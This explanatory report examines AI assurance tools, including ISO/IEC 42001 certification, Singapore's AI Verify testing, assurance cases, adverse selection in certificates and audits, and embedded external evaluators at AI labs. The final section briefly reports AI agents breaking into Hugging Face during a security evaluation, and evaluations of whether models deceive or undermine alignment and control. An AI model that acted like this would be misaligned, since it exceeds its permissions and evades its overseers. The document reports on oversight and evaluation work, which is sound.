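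Other critics think the Act is too lenient with providers. Laux and colleagues objected that the 2021 proposal let developers judge the risks of systems they profit from selling, and the same objection applies to the supplier of the hiring software. The emotion recognition study shows how self-assessment can go wrong even when researchers have nothing to sell and report their problems openly. They had a plausible reason for accepting poor results for older people, and a company with a launch date could find such reasons too.

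Trade unions object to a different part of the 2026 changes. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. The amendment took machinery like this out of the Act's high-risk procedures. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain.

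The AI Act's own rules for AI in products won't apply before August 2028 either, so their concern about the waiting time is weaker than it seems. They have better reason to worry about what the new requirements will contain and whether the requirements will be ready on time, since the standards for the Act have already missed two deadlines.

Self-assessment gives the supplier a reason to be careful if inspections are likely, because it signs a legal declaration, risks a large fine and has to show its file to any authority that asks. An outside assessor, called a notified body, would be more independent but would have the same difficulty with the hiring software as its supplier. Without a precise standard, it has no agreed basis for failing software that wrongly flags 20% of dependable young applicants.

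The complaints about burden and weakness can therefore both be right. A supplier may spend a lot of money documenting its judgements even though few of them are tightly constrained. A precise standard for hiring software could help with both problems, since the supplier would have less to work out and less room to choose a convenient measure.

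## Voluntary certificates and assurance tools

Retailers can get evidence about hiring software before December 2027. The software's supplier can already get a certificate for the way it manages AI, hire an outside tester, have the software itself certified, or write a structured argument that the software is good enough. The law doesn't require any of this, but a large customer may. For example, Microsoft requires some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI to be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*.

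### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that Viz.ai is certified against, dates from December 2023. A company that follows it has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the company has to justify leaving any of them out.

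An outside audit takes place in stages. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes the usual sequence, and LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* gives one certifier's version of the first stage. For the supplier of the hiring software, it might go as follows:

1. **Document review (Stage 1).** The auditor reads the policies and risk assessments, talks to senior managers and checks the choice of controls. One of the supplier's rules is to test every new release for age bias.
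2. **Audit of the system in operation (Stage 2).** The auditor picks several past releases, asks for the test reports and interviews the engineers. If two reports are missing, the supplier has to explain why and fix the cause.
3. **Certificate.** The certifier issues a certificate that is valid for three years.
4. **Surveillance.** An auditor returns every year to check that the supplier still follows its own rules.
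5. **Recertification.** The supplier needs a new audit to keep its certificate after the three years.

The auditor checks that the supplier ran its bias tests and acted on them, but normally doesn't run the tests again.

Auditors have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since July 2025. ISO (2025) explains that they need specialised knowledge to judge how a company handles issues such as data quality and ethics. The standard adds AI requirements to the general rules for certifiers and includes sections on competence, conflicts of interest and how long an audit should take (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use it to assess certifiers. In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certifier the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited for this work. Certificates last three years, so some issued before ISO/IEC 42006 could remain valid until mid-2028.

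### Who holds the certificate

AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* lists holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including IBM Granite, UiPath, Changi Airport and Anthropic, which received its certificate in January 2025. Smaller companies have followed, including 42Gears in November 2026, according to IT Business Net's *42Gears Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* (2026).

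Reliable totals are hard to find. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026) carries an October press release in which Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, says it is one of fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide. The real number may well be higher, since Aventra was advertising its membership of an "elite tier" and had a reason to prefer a low figure. Either way, certified companies are still a tiny share of those that sell or use AI.

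Some companies claim too much for their certificates. Aventra tells customers that they can "entirely bypass" months of vendor review. In *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI* (von Maltitz, 2026), the head of the South African company 1Stream asks whether businesses can trust the AI that speaks to their customers, and offers 1Stream's certificate as independent verification. That certificate could reasonably save a buyer some questions about who is responsible for what, but like Viz.ai's, it contains no error rates.

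A buyer should also check the certificate's scope. Thailand Business News' *Loyalty Juggernaut Advances Responsible AI with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) specifies that the certificate covers the management system behind the company's portfolio of AI agents. If a company's certificate covers only one division, it doesn't provide evidence about how the others work.

### A certified company with a poor product

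Suppose the supplier of the hiring software aims for at least 75% accuracy and checks this every quarter. Its impact assessment records that the software wrongly flags 20% of dependable applicants under 30 and 5% of older ones. A manager decides that the gap is acceptable because no customer has complained, and signs the record. The auditor finds an accuracy target, quarterly measurements, an impact assessment and a decision by the responsible person. A strict auditor might object that the manager ignored the applicants, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on wrongful rejections, so the supplier could pass.

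A drafting note in ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) records the objection that an organisation defines its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and so "may fall short" of what others would accept. Some experts therefore wanted to focus on certifying the AI system. Others thought certifying both the system and the organisation would give the strongest grounds for trust.

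Defenders of management-system standards can reply that a good process finds faults that no single test covers. Suppose two suppliers sell refund agents that each handle 10,000 requests a month. The certified supplier's agent makes 60 wrong payments a month and its competitor's makes 40, so a test before purchase would favour the competitor. Then a faulty update raises both figures to 200. The certified supplier finds and corrects the fault after a month, and ends the year with 860 wrong payments. The competitor ends the year with 800 if it takes two months to do the same, and 960 if it takes three.

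This is a good argument for monitoring, but a somewhat weaker one for the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to monitor its systems and correct faults, but the certificate doesn't show how quickly the company does so. The auditor will have seen records of past faults, and a buyer can ask for them too, to find out when the last serious fault began, when the supplier noticed it and when it was fixed. Those dates would be more useful than the certificate alone. A study of whether certified companies correct faults sooner than similar uncertified companies would be better still. Lane proposed this sort of comparison for standards in general.

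### Testing kits in Singapore

Singapore has put more effort into testing the systems. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the AI Verify testing framework in 2022, and a subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, now develops it. Companies use the framework to assess their AI against 11 principles. For conventional models, they answer questions about their processes and run software that tests fairness, robustness and explainability. AI Verify reports the results but sets no pass mark. IMDA extended the framework to generative AI in 2025.

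AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that IMDA and the foundation also ran that year. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers had to examine the whole application, including the data and software around the language model. Inaccuracy was a priority risk for at least 15 of the 17 applications, and unfair bias for at least five. Each pair chose measures to suit the application's use.

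| Application | Concern | What the testers measured |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios, which compare selection rates, by sex, race and both together |
| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing reasonable questions | The share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients | Inconsistent drafts | How similar the drafts were when the input stayed the same |
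| Changi General Hospital's tool for summarising medical reports | Wrong facts or wrong advice on follow-up | Agreement with the facts and recommendations of a medical expert |

The hospital's tester, Softserve, also checked the intermediate steps. It compared the facts the model had extracted with an expert's version, then ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which follow-up they implied. If the facts were right but the final advice was wrong, the fault had to lie in the later step. A single score for the summary could not have shown this. The score could also be high despite a serious omission, since a colonoscopy summary might include almost everything important except the number of polyps.

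Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Five reported constraints from confidentiality, privacy or security, and three had difficulty getting the same result twice. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. Three hundred cases without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, by the formula used for the refund agent. That may be enough for an internal search tool but probably not for medical advice.

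If an AI system fails on 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. In a guest article in the pilot report, the co-founder of one testing firm writes that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would give only a 63% chance.

Language models graded the output in 13 or 14 of the applications, and people usually checked a sample of the grades. These checks matter because model grades can differ from human ones. UK AISI reports that in a separate exercise on the safety of AI agents, two language models used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time on average. For most languages, the models were more lenient than the reviewers.

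The organisers chose not to seek access to the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but the pilot is therefore evidence about how to test applications, not about how good these 17 were. It also couldn't show whether two firms would reach the same conclusion about the same system. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that testers asked for standards that would lead firms to the same conclusion. Singapore has since proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the standard as a way to make results more reproducible and comparable.

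The pilot has become a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The sandbox also helped IMDA write guides for companies that want to test their own products. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) came out in January, and IMDA announced a kit for AI agents in October.

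The October kit covers an agent's actions as well as its final output. Testers examine which tools the agent used, what information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). For example, a tester who looked only at the payment would pass a refund agent that paid the right customer the right amount after reading ten other customers' files.

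On the same day, the foundation named the first five testing firms it had accredited: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only particular kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). It applies to the tester, so testing by one of these firms doesn't certify a product. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that an assessment has a defined scope, doesn't cover later changes to the product and doesn't remove all risk.

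### Certifying the AI system

IEEE CertifAIEd goes further than a test report because an independent certifier decides whether a particular product meets criteria covering accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy. (IEEE also uses the name for a qualification for people.) An assessor first identifies the product's risks in its intended use, which determine the criteria that apply, and then collects evidence from the developer. If the certifier is satisfied, the product can carry IEEE's mark.

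For the hiring software, the mark would support a claim that the product met IEEE's criteria on those ethical subjects when it was assessed. That is closer to what applicants care about than a certificate for the supplier's management. But accuracy is not one of the four subjects, so a stroke detector could presumably have clear lines of accountability and good privacy protection and still miss too many strokes.

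ISO and IEC are preparing guidance, ISO/IEC 42007, for other organisations that may want to set up their own schemes. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a draft from August 2026 on which comments closed on 3 November. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027.

Under the 2024 working draft, which may have changed since, the owner of a scheme decides which AI systems to cover, which properties to assess and against what requirements, who may do the assessing, and how to check systems after certification. The draft offers 25 properties to choose from, including accuracy, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness itself. The drafters expected most schemes to begin with only a few of these, and expected to drop any property that nobody could describe in a measurable way. A table meant to match each property with controls, assessment methods and standards was still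 empty.

The draft's list of what a certificate should contain is more useful. It includes the exact system, the requirements it met, its intended users and uses, any excluded uses, and an expiry date. A certificate for the stroke detector might read: "Version 4.2, for CT scans of adults in emergency departments; sensitivity of at least 94% on the scheme's test scans; not for children; valid until June 2028." A hospital could check whether that covered its own patients.

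Two problems could make such certificates hard to rely on. First, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for another standard, explains that assessors now describe AI systems inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare. If one assessor includes the scanner's image-processing software in "the stroke detector" and another leaves it out, their sensitivity figures describe different systems.

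The other is updates. Under the heading for patches and updates, the 2024 drafters wrote: "Not sure how to tackle this." They asked how much a developer could change a system before it needed a new assessment, and whether a certificate might stay valid until the system got worse. The second idea would require someone to keep measuring the system. Without that, if the hospital moved to version 4.3 of the stroke detector a month after certification, it would have a precise statement about software it no longer used.

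### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. A careful one also lists the doubts that could defeat the argument. Engineers have used safety cases, the best-known type, for decades. British regulators required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

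Suppose the retailer wants to let its refund agent pay small refunds without approval. It starts with this claim:

> The agent sends a refund to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 2,000 requests.

During the month of supervised use, staff checked 6,000 drafts and found no wrong recipient. That is just enough evidence for the claim, but only if staff were able to spot a wrong recipient, future requests resemble those in the trial, and the agent stays the same.

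To check the first assumption, the retailer slips 100 drafts with wrong recipients into the queue, and staff catch 80. If they catch only 80% of mistakes, the trial could have contained some that nobody noticed. The highest failure rate still compatible with the evidence is therefore higher than the retailer thought:

$$p < \frac{3}{0.8 \times 6{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}600}$$

The evidence no longer supports the claim. The retailer needs 7,500 requests without a detected mistake, or about eight more days at 200 a day. (The 80% is itself an estimate from 100 drafts, so a cautious retailer would run the trial for longer.)

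It then deals with the other doubts.

| Doubt | What the retailer does | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters may target the agent once it can pay by itself | Hires a tester, who succeeds in 6 of 300 attempts | Limits the claim to honest requests and keeps staff approval for suspicious ones |
| The supplier may change the language model | Requires notice of every update | The claim lapses until the agent passes the tests again |
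| Customers may write differently at Christmas | Has no data yet | The doubt stays open, and staff check a sample in December |

The finished claim is narrower: "Version 3 of the agent sends refunds of up to $20 to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 2,000 honest requests, outside the Christmas season." It is less impressive than the original, but the retailer now knows when it can rely on the agent and what would change its mind. A benchmark score or a certificate for the supplier could serve as evidence in such a case if someone explained how it supported the claim.

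The author of an assurance case usually wants to reach a particular conclusion, which weakens the case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway, and that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. The refund agent's case would have been just as weak if nobody had thought to insert the false drafts. An independent reviewer can look for doubts that the author missed, but needs the skill to find them and access to the evidence.

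### Britain's plan for an assurance market

The British government wants a market of independent firms to do this sort of work. In 2024 it estimated that 524 companies in the UK already supplied AI assurance, adding about £1 billion a year to the economy. In a September 2025 plan for third-party assurance, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology identified several obstacles: buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad, too few people have the right mix of skills, and assessors often can't get the information they need about a system.

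The department decided to start with the assessors. It planned to bring together a group of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as a basis for certifying or registering individual professionals later. The group would also work out what information companies should share with assessors. The department thought it was too early to accredit assurance firms because few agreed standards existed for judging their work. It also committed £11 million to a fund for new assurance methods and planned to open the fund in spring 2026.

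Unlike Britain, Singapore accredited firms before international testing standards were ready. This gives buyers a list of testers now, but risks approving methods that later prove poor. Britain avoids that risk, but a British retailer that wants its AI refund agent reviewed must still judge the reviewer for itself.

| Tool | What someone examines | Evidence | Claim it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
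| Certificate for an organisation (ISO/IEC 42001) | How a company manages its AI work | Documents, records and interviews | The company has a working system for managing AI risks | No minimum performance for any product |
| Testing kit (AI Verify and the starter kits) | An AI application, and in AI Verify also the processes behind it | Test results, logs and answers about processes | The application performed this well on these tests | No pass mark, and different testers may get different results |
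| Certificate for a system (IEEE CertifAIEd, or a future scheme based on ISO/IEC 42007) | A particular AI system in its intended use | The developer's documents and any tests the scheme requires | The system met the scheme's criteria when assessed | Covers only the chosen properties, and updates can make it out of date |
| Assurance case | One claim about one system in one setting | Any relevant evidence, with an argument and a list of doubts | The claim is justified under the stated conditions | Depends on the author and reviewers finding the important doubts |

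## Whether certificates and audits can be relied on

A certificate should raise a buyer's opinion of a system only if good systems get it more often than bad ones. Suppose half of the 1,000 refund agents on the market are good, and assessors pass 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. If every agent goes through assessment, 450 good and 200 bad ones receive certificates. The chance that a certified agent is good is then

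$$\frac{450}{450 + 200} \approx 69\%$$

That is a clear improvement on 50%, though nearly a third of the certified agents are still bad.

Most AI certificates are voluntary, and the makers who apply may differ from those who don't. A well-known maker of a good agent may see no need for a certificate, while the maker of a bad one wants any reassurance it can buy. If 20% of the good makers and 50% of the bad ones apply, assessors see 100 good agents and 250 bad ones. They pass 90 of the good and 100 of the bad:

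$$\frac{90}{90 + 100} \approx 47\%$$

A certified agent is now a slightly worse choice than one picked at random, even though the assessors are exactly as careful as before. Economists call this adverse selection. Writing the calculation as odds separates the assessors' work from the makers' decisions to apply:

$$\underbrace{\frac{50}{50}}_{\text{on the market}} \times \underbrace{\frac{20}{50}}_{\text{who applies}} \times \underbrace{\frac{90}{40}}_{\text{who passes}} = 0.9$$

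Odds of 0.9 to 1 equal a probability of 47%. Assessors who still pass 90% of good agents would have to pass fewer than 36% of bad ones to offset the mix of applicants.

| Who applies | Bad agents that pass | Chance that a certified agent is good |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 69% |
| 20% of good makers, 50% of bad ones | 40% | 47% |
| 20% of good makers, 50% of bad ones | 10% | 78% |
| 50% of good makers, 20% of bad ones | 40% | 85% |

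In the last row, makers of good agents are keener to apply, perhaps because they expect to pass. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI certificates, so it isn't clear which row is closest to the truth. Researchers have measured something similar for websites.

### Online trust seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared certified and uncertified sites among about 529,000 popular ones. The data on their behaviour came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

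Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from applicants it refused. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It received 3,416 complaints about its members between January 2003 and Edelman's study, and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

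A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. An average group of that size would have had about seven, so the stricter checks may have helped, but chance could also explain the difference. The checks were slow, and the programme later closed to new applicants.

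TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a programme can improve each site that joins and still attract sites that were worse to begin with. Even a high failure rate doesn't guarantee that a certificate is reliable. In the refund agents example, assessors reject 160 of 350 applicants (46%), and the certificate still misleads.

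Some of this applies to AI. Companies choose and pay the firms that certify them to ISO/IEC 42001, and buyers may read more into a certificate than the standard covers, as shoppers did with a seal for privacy policies. But ISO/IEC 42001 auditors interview staff and inspect records, which is closer to BBBOnLine's approach than to TRUSTe's. Edelman's result is a good reason to ask who applies for AI certificates, but finding out whether those certificates have the same problem would take a similar comparison of certified and uncertified AI products. That would be much harder, because no program can test half a million AI products and count their mistakes.

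### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even if every company has to undergo an audit, the auditor needs a reason to report bad news. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to see whether better incentives would make these reports more honest. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

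1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to pay for proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' readings earned more.

The other plants still chose and paid their own auditors, and their audit reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for fine-particle air pollution, most of them just below it. When engineers measured the same pollution, 59% of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. These plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical plant would have cost about 40,000, so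 some auditors probably never took the measurements.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that didn't pay them. In response to the new system, plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

Gujarat already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. The standard for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also covers competence and conflicts of interest, but the experiment suggests that such rules may not be enough while the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

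Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, and they warn that the results may not apply to other sectors. Two differences matter when applying the results to AI. Engineers who measure the same chimney a few days later can expect a similar figure, while two AI testers may choose different data and measures. Repeating an AI audit would therefore reveal a dishonest auditor only if both testers had to follow the same procedure. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports might have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

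### Bias audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on certain automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of applicants selected from each sex and racial group, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

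The retailer's hiring software has an impact ratio of about 0.63 for applicants under 30, but a New York audit wouldn't have to report this because the law doesn't cover age.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but the published figures were often not enough to determine whether a tool was biased.

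The most common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. If a tool selects 100 of 200 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.9. But if another 50 applicants didn't state their race, and all of them were Black and rejected, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were Black and selected, the ratio would be almost 1.3.

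Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They consider this unlikely, and the figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the others.

Other audits hardly tested the software. The law allows invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to favour no group, so such an audit will probably look fair however the software treats real people. Employers can also publish results pooled from several companies, and readers often can't tell whether any of the data came from the employer that published them. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers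 found no published case in which that auditor failed a tool.

The audits are compulsory, but employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software falls under the law. Gerchick and colleagues recount that an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), found only 13 different audit reports. It could not count the many employers without a report as lawbreakers, because they might have concluded that the law didn't apply to them. Self-selection is a problem here too, since an employer that expects a bad result has a reason to give human recruiters slightly more say, at least on paper, and skip the audit.

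Enforcement was weak as well. The State Comptroller reviewed the city's work in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including better handling of complaints.

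Of the three cases, New York's is the closest to AI certification, but it covers one narrow kind of audit, and its main failings were in data and enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues worked from published summaries, so they couldn't tell whether auditors had distorted their results as those in Gujarat did. To find out, someone would have to repeat a sample of the audits with the original data.

### A case for independent certification

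*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that a better kind of certificate could reward companies for trustworthy AI. It starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for a good one. An honest seller therefore can't recover the cost of quality. A company that spends heavily on AI safety has the same problem. If it publishes its system's weaknesses, regulators, competitors and people who want to sue can use them against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids this.

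Investors can't easily tell the companies apart either. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

They also compared ten existing instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and IEEE CertifAIEd. None requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it affects. Their proposed certificate would have to:

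- judge systems in actual use, and keep judging them after release
- separate the people who build a system from those who evaluate it
- produce comparable results, so that buyers can rank systems
- measure benefits as well as harms
- express the result in a form that buyers can use, with higher levels for stronger evidence

To certify the hiring software, an assessor would examine not only its error rates but also how recruiters use its predictions, whether rejected applicants can appeal, and whether the retailer's staff stay longer. Whether staff stay longer because of the software is hard to establish, since the warehouse may also have raised wages.

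One objection that Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider is that companies lack the measurement infrastructure for such a certificate. They reply that leading AI developers already have test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could standardise and verify. A basic level of certification could rely on this evidence, and higher levels could require more as methods improve.

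This reply is only partly convincing. Much of the existing evidence consists of tests on models, which the same paper criticises for not showing what happens in use. A certificate at the basic level could therefore have the same fault it was supposed to correct. The supplier of the hiring software may also have few records, because it isn't a leading AI developer.

The other objection is that regulation is preferable to voluntary certification, because a legislature, unlike a certifier, has democratic authority and can force companies to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept this but argue that laws take time to pass and that certificates can inform buyers in the meantime. Under their plan, the law would set minimum requirements, standards would fill in the details, and certifiers would check compliance. They point to a Connecticut law of June 2026 that sets up a pilot for independent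 organisations to verify AI systems against goals the state defines.

The history of online seals suggests that using certificates while waiting for a law is risky. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission endorsed them as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation, and Edelman's results came a decade later. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to complement regulation, but a government reluctant to regulate could still treat them as a reason to wait.

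Buyers may not care enough about certification, because many choose on price or convenience. One proposed solution is to build certification into purchasing rules, insurance and investors' checks. SOC 2, a type of independent report on data security, spread when large customers began to demand it from suppliers.

Adverse selection could also be reduced if major customers required a certificate from every supplier of refund agents. Makers of good and bad agents would all have to apply, and the chance that a certified agent was good would rise from 47% to 69%. But a compulsory certificate also gives the maker of a bad agent a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat could look for lenient auditors. The proposal calls for certifiers without conflicts of interest, public-interest governance and regular checks that different certifiers agree. It doesn't specify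 who would choose and pay the certifiers, which was central to the changes in Gujarat.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Leading AI developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators access to work that used to be internal. Evaluators often used to test only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage is too late. Its main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says the problem arose so early in development that tests of a final model could not have caught it. An outsider who sees only the model also can't assess the company's monitoring or its response to warnings, which can matter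 as much as the model.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

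METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

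Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked under weaker terms than METR did in its later assessment, since Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely. Anthropic removed nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions, but they had seen only the risk report and so had little confidential information to reveal. METR's assessment has more redactions partly because its staff saw more, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is.

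In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's efforts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

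The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that OpenAI's own tests miss deception, since customers may already be relying on those tests.

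Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised assessors "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that the company admitted them voluntarily.

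The earlier cases suggest several conditions for comparing the two companies' arrangements.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses the assessor | Gujarat | No | No |
| The assessor doesn't depend on the company for money | Gujarat, online seals | Anthropic wants evaluators without equity or financial dependence | OpenAI's rules cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods |
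| The assessor examines the real system | New York | Yes, with employee-like access | Yes, within an agreed scope |
| Readers learn what is missing | New York | METR can disclose redactions and whether they matter | Apollo Research can explain the limits of its work |
| Outsiders can check the evidence | Gujarat | Not where Anthropic redacts it | Not where OpenAI redacts it |

Both arrangements give assessors better access than New York's audits do. Anthropic's terms are also clearer about missing evidence than many of those audits. Both companies still choose their own assessors, a choice that Gujarat's plants had to give up.

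Before the October terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The experiment in Gujarat offers limited reassurance about the first point, because the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. But those incentives were financial, and paying auditors centrally would do little about friendships. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down after a bad report, while METR's main power is to publish. Publication may still be effective, because a company that ended the arrangement after a critical report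 would attract attention.

These assessments also have a different purpose from a product certificate. They cover dangers from the developers' most capable models, so a hospital would learn nothing from them about missed strokes. They could still help with stroke software built on one of those models, if the hospital's supplier knew what to look for.

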